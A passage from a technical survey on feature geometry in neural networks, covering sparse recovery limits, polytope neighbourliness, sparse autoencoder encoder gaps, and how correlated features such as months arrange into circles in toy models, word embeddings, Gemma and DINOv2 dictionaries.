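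Whether features form small polytopes also depends on the model's output function. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Adam Scherlis and colleagues with a quadratic output, where features of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. For a feature $f$ with mean zero, the kurtosis is $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$. If a feature is present with probability $p$, takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often when present, and is zero otherwise, its kurtosis is $1/p$, so it can share dimensions only if it is present on fewer than a third of inputs. The features that share dimensions in this model tend to form one large block instead of small polytopes, so superposition does not imply pentagons or tetrahedra, even when all the features are independent.

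The shapes also change when features depend on each other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), features with a circular pattern of correlations lie on a circle in the narrowest networks and form antipodal pairs in somewhat wider ones.

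## When several active features can be recovered from one activation

With $m$ features in $n < m$ dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths add up to the same activation vector. A decoder therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. Sparse coding prefers the combination with the fewest active features, but finding it can mean searching through an enormous number of sets. The usual substitute minimises the sum of absolute strengths:

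$$\min_f \sum_i |f_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i w_i = x.$$

A linear program solves this L1 problem, with the extra constraint $f_i \geq 0$ if the strengths cannot be negative. Whether the solution is the true combination depends on the polytope whose corners are the feature directions.

### Two active features in the pentagon

The table uses the regular pentagon from the toy models, with directions of length one and features numbered 1 to 5 in order. It compares the non-negative L1 solution with a ReLU decoder that has tied weights and a bias of −0.309.

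| Active features | ReLU output | L1 solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1 at 0.69 | 1 at 1 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 1 and 2 at 1 | 1 and 2 at 1 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 0.5 | 1 and 2 at 0.35 | 1 and 2 at 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 | 2 at 0.31 | 2 at 0.62 |
| 1 at strength 1, 3 at strength 0.4 | 1 at 0.37, 2 at 0.12 | 1 at 0.6, 2 at 0.25 |

The ReLU decoder recovers features 1 and 2 exactly when both are at full strength, because each adds 0.309 to the other's reading and the bias subtracts 0.309. At other strengths, the amount added no longer matches the bias, so the readings are not all exact. The L1 solution is exact for adjacent features whatever their strengths.

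Both decoders fail when features 1 and 3 are active together, because $w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$. The activation vector is identical to the one that feature 2 alone produces at strength 0.618, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart without outside knowledge, such as that active features always have strength 1.

### Recovery as a question about faces

A face of a polytope is the part that touches a hyperplane when the whole polytope lies on one side of that hyperplane, such as a corner, an edge or a flat side. Non-negative codes whose strengths add up to one form a simplex with one corner per feature. The dictionary projects this simplex into activation space and sends its corners to the feature directions $w_i$. Some of the simplex's faces remain faces of the projected polytope, while others pass through its interior. In the pentagon, the edge between features 1 and 2 remains an edge,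 but the edge between features 1 and 3 becomes a diagonal.

Suppose the corners of the active set $S$ span a face that does not contain the origin, with no other corner on it. Then some vector $c$ satisfies

$$w_i \cdot c = 1 \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad w_j \cdot c < 1 \ \text{ for } j \notin S.$$

(If the polytope does not surround the origin, the origin counts as an extra corner.) Let $g$ be any non-negative code for the same activation vector $x$. The true strengths add up to $c \cdot x$, and

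$$c \cdot x = \sum_i g_i\,(w_i \cdot c) \leq \sum_i g_i,$$

with equality only if $g$ uses no feature outside $S$. Every code that uses another feature therefore has a larger sum. If the directions in $S$ are also linearly independent, the true code is the only minimiser.

For signed codes, the corners are $w_i$ and $-w_i$, and the polytope is the projection of a cross-polytope. A cross-polytope is the set of codes whose absolute strengths sum to at most one, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. The vector $c$ must then give $+1$ or $-1$ on the active features, matching their signs, and a value strictly between $-1$ and $1$ on all others. Jean-Jacques Fuchs had shown that this condition is sufficient, and Plumbley proves in *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* that it is also necessary.

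A linear program can check this condition for each of an SAE's activation patterns by searching for a vector $c$ whose inner product is 1 with every active decoder column and less than 1 with every other column. For features 1 and 3 of the pentagon, the only candidate points along $w_2$ and has length 3.24, so its inner product with $w_2$ is 3.24 and the test fails. When a pattern fails, another code gives the same reconstruction with no larger sum of coefficients. Passing shows that a pattern can be recovered from its own reconstruction, but not that its units match the network's features. The decoder columns should have length one, because a longer column needs a smaller coefficient to make the same contribution, which biases the comparison of sums in its favor.

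### Neighbourly polytopes

A polytope is $k$-neighbourly if every set of $k$ corners spans a face. For the centrally symmetric polytopes of signed codes, the definition leaves out sets that contain two opposite corners. The hull of the feature directions and the origin is outwardly $k$-neighbourly if every set of $k$ corners other than the origin spans a face. (Conventions differ by one: *Restricted isometry property of matrices with independent columns and neighborly polytopes* (2009) requires this only for sets of fewer than $k$ corners.)

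David Donoho and Jared Tanner proved that the hull is outwardly $k$-neighbourly if and only if every non-negative code with at most $k$ active features is the unique L1 solution. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) restates this theorem. Donoho's earlier theorem for signed codes, which Plumbley uses, has the same form, with central neighbourliness in place of outward neighbourliness.

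The shapes in the toy models differ widely by this standard.

| Shape | Pairs of features | Pairs that are recoverable | Largest $k$ for which every set of $k$ is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Square antiprism | 28 | 16 | 1 |

The sign of the interference between two active features does not predict whether both can be recovered. In the pentagon, only pairs with positive inner products are recoverable, but in the tetrahedron every pair is recoverable even though all the inner products are negative. When a network combines several such shapes in perpendicular subspaces, a set of active features is recoverable exactly when the features within each subspace are recoverable. For example, with fifteen perpendicular antipodal pairs, up to 15 active features can be recovered, provided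 that no two belong to the same pair.

### Why non-negativity helps

Without the constraint that strengths be nonnegative, L1 minimization could not recover even adjacent pairs of the pentagon's features. Allowing negative strengths would add five corners to the polytope, making it a regular decagon. The corner $-w_4$ would lie between $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $w_1 + w_2 = -1.618\,w_4$. If features 1 and 2 were both active at strength 1, L1 minimization would return feature 4 at −1.618 instead, because that solution has an L1 norm of 1.618 rather than 2.

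*Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (Khajehnejad, Dimakis and colleagues, 2009) expresses the advantage of non-negative codes through the difference $v$ obtained by subtracting the true code from a rival code. Both codes produce the same activation vector, so $\sum_i v_i w_i = 0$. A non-negative rival can lower only the strengths of active features, so $v$ must be non-negative outside the active set. Recovery requires every non-zero $v$ of this kind to have a positive sum. For features 1 and 3 of the pentagon, $v = (-1,\ 0.618,\ -1,\ 0,\ 0)$ has a sum of −1.38, so the rival has a smaller total strength and recovery fails. If codes can be signed, the entries of $v$ can have any signs, so there are more rivals to exclude.

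Non-negativity can make the L1 penalty unnecessary. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, prove that non-negative least squares recovers sparse codes, with an error proportional to the noise, if the dictionary meets a standard requirement for sparse recovery and some direction has a positive inner product with every feature direction. The toy models' polytopes violate the second condition because they surround the origin. For example, the pentagon's five feature directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all five strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. The L1 penalty is still needed here to select the code whose strengths have the smallest sum.

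Plumbley reports from Donoho's work that, in $n > 2$ dimensions with at least $n+2$ features, no dictionary can guarantee L1 recovery of every signed code with more than $(n+1)/3$ active features, or 256 when $n = 768$. For non-negative codes, Kueng and Jung cite a construction by Fuchs that reaches $(n-1)/2$, or 383 for the same $n$.

### How many active features a random dictionary allows

In a high-dimensional polytope, most pairs of corners can be joined by edges, whereas in a many-sided polygon most pairs are joined by a diagonal through the interior. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, calculate how many faces survive projection when the dictionary's entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. The table gives the limits when there are half as many dimensions as features. The brackets show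 the number of active features for 768 dimensions and 1,536 features.

| Codes | Almost all active sets recoverable up to | All active sets recoverable up to |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | $0.558\,n$ (429) | $0.134\,n$ (103) |
| Signed | $0.385\,n$ (296) | $0.089\,n$ (69) |

"Almost all" means that the share of recoverable sets approaches one as the dimension grows. A randomly chosen non-negative code with between 103 and 429 active features is almost certainly recoverable, although some sets are not. The limits are sharp, so above 429 the share no longer approaches one.

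When features far outnumber dimensions, the number of dimensions needed for $k$ active features is approximately

$$n \approx 2k \ln\frac{m}{n} \ \text{ for almost all sets}, \qquad n \approx 2e\,k \ln\frac{m}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,n} \ \text{ for all sets}.$$

These formulas are for non-negative codes. For signed codes, the first formula is the same and the second has $\sqrt{\pi}$ in place of $2\sqrt{\pi}$. The condition that guarantees recovery of every set is thus eventually stricter by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

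Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2015), in *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms*, give the exact curve for almost all signed codes. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution, each $\alpha > 0$ gives one point on it:

$$\frac{n}{m} = \frac{2\phi(\alpha)}{\alpha + 2\left(\phi(\alpha) - \alpha\Phi(-\alpha)\right)}, \qquad \frac{k}{n} = 1 - \frac{\alpha\,\Phi(-\alpha)}{\phi(\alpha)}.$$

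For 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, $\alpha = 1.94$ gives a limit of about 126 active features. The corresponding limit for non-negative codes is about 156. Many SAEs activate fewer than 100 units per input, which is below both limits for a random dictionary of this size.

An older guarantee uses only $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between any two directions, and ensures recovery when $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. This condition is easy to compute but far stricter than necessary. For the same random dictionary, $\mu$ is about 0.2, so the condition guarantees recovery only when at most two features are active.

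These limits may not apply to a trained dictionary. Bayati and colleagues prove that the curve does not require Gaussian entries, but they still assume that the entries are independent. The "almost all" limits also assume that the active set is chosen independently of the dictionary. A network learns its directions from the same data that determine which features occur together, so the combinations that occur could be easier or harder to recover than random ones. Applying the linear program to observed patterns avoids this second assumption.

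### Comparison with linear reading

Papers often give the scaling as $k \log(m/k)$ without a constant. Klindt and colleagues plot this bound for the embedding sizes of several real models, and Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use it to estimate that 920 dimensions suffice for a million features with 100 active. The constant matters here, because Donoho and Tanner's formula gives about 1,300 dimensions for almost all sets of active features and over 2,500 for all of them. A hidden size of 4,096, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues take as typical, exceeds both.

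A linear decoder, which reads each feature with one fixed vector, needs far more dimensions. If it must work for every combination of $k$ features, the number required grows almost as fast as $k^2$, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues put this worst-case number at 20,000 for the same example. But Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that for any one fixed set of active features, a number proportional to $k \log m$ is enough with high probability, where the constant depends on the permitted error. A linear decoder can therefore work on most inputs even when the space has too few dimensions for it to work on all of them.

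### Why a one-step encoder recovers less

An SAE encoder computes each unit's value in one step, using a single vector $e_i$ and a bias. In the pentagon, the L1 solution recovers every feature that is active alone and every pair of adjacent features. No one-step encoder can recover all of these, even if its encoder vectors differ from the dictionary vectors.

Unit 2 must give the same output for feature 2 whether or not feature 1 is present, so $e_2 \cdot w_1 = 0$. By the same argument for feature 3, $e_2 \cdot w_3 = 0$. But $w_1$ and $w_3$ span the plane, so $e_2$ must be zero, and the unit cannot respond to anything. The L1 solution avoids this because it uses a different linear map in each wedge between neighbouring directions. It computes feature 2's value using a vector perpendicular to $w_1$ in one wedge and a vector perpendicular to $w_3$ in the next.

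*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves the general result. If all pairs of features can occur together, each encoder vector must be perpendicular to every feature direction but its own. The table of readings $e_i \cdot w_j$ is then diagonal with rank $m$, which is impossible when the vectors have only $n < m$ dimensions. The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse code, so it is consistent with earlier proofs that a one-step encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right active set for most random codes.

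Finding which features are active is a separate problem from finding their strengths. A TopK encoder with $K = 2$, zero biases and encoder vectors equal to the pentagon's directions selects the right two units for every adjacent pair, because their directions are the two nearest to the activation vector. But it gives the wrong values for those units. When both features have strength 1, for example, each value is 1.31. Refitting the values of the selected units by least squares recovers the exact strengths.

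Matching pursuit, an alternative, selects the unit that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. On the same pair, it finds the right units in two steps and assigns them values of 1.31 and 0.90. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the values of all selected units after each step and returns 1 and 1.

### Measurements of the gap

The amortisation gap is how far an encoder's codes fall short of the best sparse codes for the same activation vectors. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input.

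O'Neill and colleagues tested methods for recovering features on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered feature strengths.

- Given the true codes as training targets, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a one-step encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.
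- With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with a hidden layer scored almost 10 per cent higher than the one-step encoder, and optimising each code individually scored highest.
- When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, sparse coding recovered the strengths over 10 per cent better than the SAE. It also learned a dictionary about 10 per cent closer to the true one.

The small test is hard because three active features in eight dimensions is a ratio of 0.375, just below the limit of 0.385 for signed codes, and in so few dimensions many sets of active features cannot be recovered even below the limit. The feature strengths also came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so some were negative. A ReLU code cannot represent negative values, so some of sparse coding's advantage may come from being able to represent them.

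On activation vectors from GPT-2 small, the same researchers compared three methods with 16,896 units each. An encoder with a hidden layer had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active units (31 against 36). Its units were also easier to interpret. When a language model described each unit and a second copy used the description to predict where the unit would be active, the median F1 was 0.83 for this encoder and about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding with 100 optimisation steps per batch was no more interpretable than the SAE and had a higher error of 0.070, which the researchers attribute partly to poor tuning. The SAE had a ReLU encoder, so these results do not show how large the gap would be for TopK or JumpReLU.

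*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit on a dictionary whose columns each have seven non-zero entries. Their active sets overlapped by about 82 per cent. Matching pursuit's relative error was 0.024 lower, which the paper attributes to refitting the values. Matching pursuit was 2.6 times slower on this dictionary but about 11,000 times slower on an ordinary dense one, so the paper uses it only as an offline check.

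Better inference cannot make up for a bad dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data from which they withheld certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. The SAEs failed. FISTA, an iterative algorithm for the L1 problem, also failed when it used the SAE's dictionary, but with the true dictionary it recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale they tried. The SAE's decoder columns pointed in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning found better directions in small problems but also failed when there were many features.

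This fits the results of O'Neill and colleagues, who found a clear benefit from individual optimisation when the dictionary was correct. It also suggests that a weak encoder is mainly harmful during training, when its inaccurate codes affect the dictionary. Replacing the encoder of a finished SAE should therefore bring a limited gain.

Several newer methods use better inference during training as well. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that an SAE with matching pursuit as its encoder can use more or fewer steps after training, and that each extra step refines the reconstruction. TopK SAEs, by contrast, often become unstable when $K$ is much larger than in training, according to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Vompa proposes an encoder with learned iterative refinement, which recovers features beyond the limits of linear reading.

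The true codes are unknown in real networks, so the evidence there is indirect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes to detect known properties of text. Individually optimised codes with a learned dictionary did better than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On the smaller Pythia-70M, this was the only unsupervised method that did better than classifiers trained directly on the activation vectors. Other changes to the encoder have helped less. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that LocA-SAE, which divides the encoder into groups, eliminated dead units on Gemma but scored below a standard SAE on a similar test.

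## How correlated features are arranged in toy models and trained dictionaries

The toy models produce regular polytopes when their features occur independently, but features of real text do not occur independently. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a passage of computer code rarely mentions either.

In 2024 some interpretability researchers argued that superposition alone cannot explain where features lie. If it could, a perfect SAE, with a clear description of every unit and a record of when each is active, would lose nothing if its units' directions were swapped for any other nearly perpendicular set. But the directions for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and two-dimensional maps of dictionaries place units with related meanings near each other. Packing features to minimize interference explains neither pattern.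 One reply was that a full list of the correlations between features would already contain nearly all of this structure. How far the features' co-occurrence determines their directions is an empirical question.

Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week.

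### Interference that helps

In the toy model with $m$ features and $n$ dimensions, the network's output for feature $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

If the features are independent, the sum over the other features is noise, and the network does best to make it small or negative. But when features are correlated, the other features carry information about feature $i$, so the sum can push the output towards the right answer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this constructive interference.

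To see how it works, leave out the ReLU and measure each strength as a deviation from its average, which the biases supply. Let $W$ be the matrix with columns $w_i$. The output is then $W^\top W f$. Now suppose that the lists of strengths vary only within an $n$-dimensional subspace. The network can reconstruct them all perfectly by making $W^\top W$ the orthogonal projection $P$ onto that subspace, because a projection leaves vectors in its subspace unchanged. The $i$-th entry of the equation $Pf = f$ gives

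$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j = \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big) f_i.$$

The interference is thus proportional to the feature's own strength, and it supplies exactly what the short direction $w_i$ leaves out.

This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths $\|w_i\|^2$ are the diagonal entries of $P$, so their sum equals the sum of its eigenvalues. A projection onto $n$ dimensions has $n$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, hence

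$$\sum_i \|w_i\|^2 = n.$$

A network that filters out interference cannot use one feature to help reconstruct another, so each feature it stores needs a squared length of about 1, for a total of about $m$. The best pentagon needs even more, with a total of 6.8 for five features. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours the projection, most strongly when $n$ is much smaller than $m$.

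Real data never fit a small subspace exactly, so the best linear network, which projects onto the $n$ leading principal components, loses the remaining variance. A ReLU with negative biases can remove some of the resulting false readings, so a network can use both mechanisms at once.

Suppose twelve features, one per month, have directions spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each with a squared length of 1/6, for a total of 2. If the features' strengths follow a cosine over the year that peaks in January, January itself contributes one sixth of its reading and the other eleven months contribute the rest. If January alone is above its average by 1, its reading is only 0.17, and December and February each read 0.14, so the arrangement works only for inputs that follow the usual pattern.

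### Twelve features with a yearly cycle

The researchers trained autoencoders on data of roughly this kind. To generate an input, they pick a point $\theta$ on the yearly circle and switch on the feature of each month $k$, at angle $\theta_k$, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5\cos(\theta - \theta_k) - 2)}}.$$

With the default settings, if $\theta$ falls on January, January is active with 95 per cent probability, its neighbours with 91 per cent, months two steps away with 62 per cent, and July with less than 0.1 per cent.

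Without a ReLU, the network projects onto the leading principal components however many dimensions it has. With a ReLU, it does the same below six dimensions, so the months lie on a circle. From six to ten dimensions, it arranges the features in antipodal pairs instead of a circle. With twelve dimensions, every feature has its own perpendicular direction and the yearly cycle is no longer visible in the weights.

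The switch at six dimensions makes sense, because six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve directions can avoid positive inner products. The network can also improve considerably on the circle, because the two leading components capture only about 65 per cent of the total variance. Each month is switched on or off separately, so the other months cannot fully predict it. Correlations still affect the arrangement after the switch, since the network pairs features that rarely occur together.

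### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The same researchers built a more realistic test, Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS), in which the true features are known, unlike in a language model. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input records which of these words appear in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A ReLU autoencoder learned to compress 1.6 million of these inputs.

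With 200 dimensions, the word directions form clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. With 800 dimensions the clusters fade, but weight decay brings them back, as the argument about weights predicts. The clusters appear in plots made with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. Two other methods of this kind gave similar plots.

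A word can lie in the right cluster even if the network hardly represents it. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters, where $R^2$ is the share of a word's variance that the reconstruction accounts for. The network places such a word near the words it usually occurs with, but stores little that is specific to it.

The twelve month directions form a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. Principal component analysis of the twelve month entries in the raw input lists also gives a circle in calendar order. No two month directions are perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovers the months from the compressed vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The researchers call this linear superposition, meaning that the features overlap but a decoder can separate them without a ReLU.

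Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with. When "Christmas" is the only word present, its output is 0.2 instead of 1. Adding "December" raises it, but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel, so a text that lists every month does not produce a false output for "Christmas". The output for "Beatles" is close to zero when no other word is present, yet its $R^2$ on real text is above 0.5. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation texts that contained it.

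Not all words rely on their context in this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. More than half of the vocabulary apparently fell below the threshold. Frequency also affects how wide the network must be before a shape disappears. The months become perpendicular at a width where the rarer Roman numerals still lie in an ordered arrangement.

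Longer stretches of text strengthen the correlations too, and make the learned code more linear. Still, clusters and a circle of weekdays also appeared in another collection of web text with stretches of ten records, and clusters and a circle of months appeared in a two-layer transformer.

### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle for word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on which words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$. Earlier work had shown that the vectors' principal components follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix $M$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The entries of $M$ are close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$.

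Suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$. Then, for each whole number $k$,

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d) \cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12},$$

and the same holds with sines on both sides of the first equation. Each $\lambda_k$ from $k=1$ to $5$ therefore has a cosine and a sine as eigenvectors. Together they give month $i$ the coordinates

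$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k i}{12}\Big),$$

up to a common factor, and these points lie on a circle. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, so the first two coordinates go around once per year. The next two go around twice, which gives the circle a ripple in higher dimensions.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked these predictions on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The distance between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their co-occurrence. The median angle between successive months was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second; the theory predicts 30 and 60. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months' labels. The shuffled figure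 is well above zero because the comparison allows a best-fitting rotation or reflection in each plane.

Storan and colleagues also extend the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, transposing or inverting all the chords has little effect on the co-occurrence of major and minor chords. From this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for each kind of chord, and the positions match the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

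Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a matrix for 25,000 words, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the correct order. The information about their order comes from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Many words share this seasonal pattern, so it produces large eigenvalues, and changing the few entries between months has little effect on them. Number words, which are not seasonal, could not restore the circle.

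The predictions also match the month vectors inside large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings. The theory leaves out the effect of context in these models. If a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer.

Features can form a circle without being correlated. The researchers who built BOWS trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations to exploit. The first network still arranged the numbers on circles, and the second stored a map of the cities. Linear probes could read the coordinates of held-out cities from this map with an $R^2$ of 0.98. These networks represent sines, cosines and coordinates because they compute with them. The map network's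 accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed the coordinates. Attributing a circle to correlations therefore requires checking that the features do occur together in a circular pattern.

### Measuring a trained dictionary

In a real network the features are unknown, so the analyst measures an SAE's dictionary instead. They first drop dead units and scale the decoder columns to unit length, rescaling the activations to compensate.

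The inner products of all pairs of columns then give a histogram of cosines, which can be compared with two baselines. One is a set of random directions, and the other is a Grassmannian frame, the set of directions whose largest absolute cosine is as small as possible. The table gives both baselines for 32,000 units in 768 dimensions, using the theoretical limit in place of the Grassmannian frame.

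| Measurement | Random directions | Maximally spread directions |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square of the cosines | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Largest absolute cosine | About 0.21 | 0.036 |
| Singular values | About 5.5 to 7.5 | All 6.5 |

The typical cosine cannot distinguish the two baselines, so the tails of the histogram matter most.

The singular values $s_k$ of the decoder matrix describe the dictionary's overall shape. If a few are much larger than the rest, the columns lie mostly in a few dimensions. The singular values can be computed from the frame operator, which is much smaller than the Gram matrix, the full table of inner products, with a billion entries here. Ivanov and colleagues note that the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values.

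The histogram and the singular values are not independent evidence, because

$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 = \sum_k s_k^4.$$

If a dictionary's singular values are uneven, some cosines must be larger. For example, if random directions filled only 200 of the 768 dimensions, their typical cosine would double to 0.07, even without clusters. A useful third baseline is therefore a set of random directions with the same singular values as the dictionary. Only cosines beyond that baseline indicate clusters or pairs.

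Antipodal pairs, which have cosines near −1, need a separate search because a clustering method that treats low cosines as a lack of relation will put the two opposite features in different groups.

The last measurement compares directions with co-activation. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the co-activation of units $i$ and $j$ as

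$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}},$$

which is 0 if they are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. They prove that neither measure constrains the other, even in an SAE with perfect reconstruction. For example, two units can share one direction but be active on different inputs, which gives a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. Two units with perpendicular directions can always be active together. Any link between the two measures is therefore a finding about the data, the network or the training of the SAE.

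### Parallelograms, lobes and a power law in Gemma

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of this kind on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. It first looked for parallelograms. If the vector from a country to its capital is always the same, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the vectors differ only in length. The study clustered the differences between all pairs of SAE directions, but found mostly noise.

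The network's own activation vectors for pairs of words with known relations rarely formed parallelograms either, partly because the main direction of variation in an early layer reflected word length, which has nothing to do with meaning. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions that separate labelled groups while keeping each group's members close together. When the activations were projected onto these directions, the differences between paired words formed a tight cluster for each relation, and the parallelograms appeared.

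This evidence is weaker than it looks in the pictures. LDA uses the labels to choose its directions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can separate small groups whose members have nothing in common. A convincing test would check for parallelograms in word pairs that weren't used to choose the directions.

For structure at a larger scale, they ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 units in layer 12 were active in the same block of 256 tokens (words or word fragments). They compared several measures of co-occurrence, of which the phi coefficient agreed best with the directions:

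$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij} - q_i\,q_j}{\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)\;q_j(1-q_j)}}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of blocks in which unit $i$ is active, and $q_{ij}$ is the share in which units $i$ and $j$ are both active. The choice of measure matters for sparse units. If two units are each active in 1 per cent of blocks, their phi is 0.49 when half of each unit's active blocks are shared and about zero when the units are independent. The simple matching coefficient, the share of blocks where both units are in the same state, is 0.99 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

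Grouping units by phi, without using their directions, gave two "lobes", one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Dividing the units into three groups split the English lobe into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues tested whether the lobes are also separate in space. They grouped the units again by the cosines of their directions and measured the agreement between the two groupings, which was 954 standard deviations above the value for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a unit's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These results rule out chance, but they do not measure the strength of the link, because with 16,000 units even a weak link would be many standard deviations from chance.

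At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how much the cloud of SAE directions varies along each of its 100 leading principal components. The variance fell off as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. The first component therefore has about nine times the variance of the hundredth in the middle layer, and about three times in the early and late layers. If the directions were random and equally spread, the variance would be nearly the same for every component. Li and colleagues say they cannot explain why any of this structure forms.

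### The DINOv2 dictionary

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a dictionary for the vision model DINOv2, which converts each image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers. Nearly all of these vectors represent small patches of the image. The dictionary is an SAE with 32,000 units, of which about eight are active per vector, and it explains over 88 per cent of the variance.

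The cosines have heavier tails than those of random directions, and much heavier than those of a Grassmannian frame. Training started from random directions, so it moved the dictionary away from maximal spread. The singular values also fall faster than in either baseline. Fel and colleagues suggest that the activation vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the SAE reduces its error by placing more units along those directions. This may not be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found a much steeper decay in Gemma's SAE directions than in its activation vectors.

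The SAE's design could also contribute, because each dictionary direction had to be a weighted average of activation vectors. The dictionary therefore takes on the uneven shape of the activation cloud, which neither baseline has.

A small number of feature pairs are almost exactly antipodal. Many of these pairs represent opposites, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. They differ from the antipodal pairs in the toy models, where two independent features share a dimension. A non-negative code needs two units to represent both ends of one axis, so a pair of opposites may represent the positive and negative values of a single property.

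Fel and colleagues selected the 100 most important units for each of three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. The directions of the units in each set were more similar to one another and spanned fewer dimensions than those in random sets.

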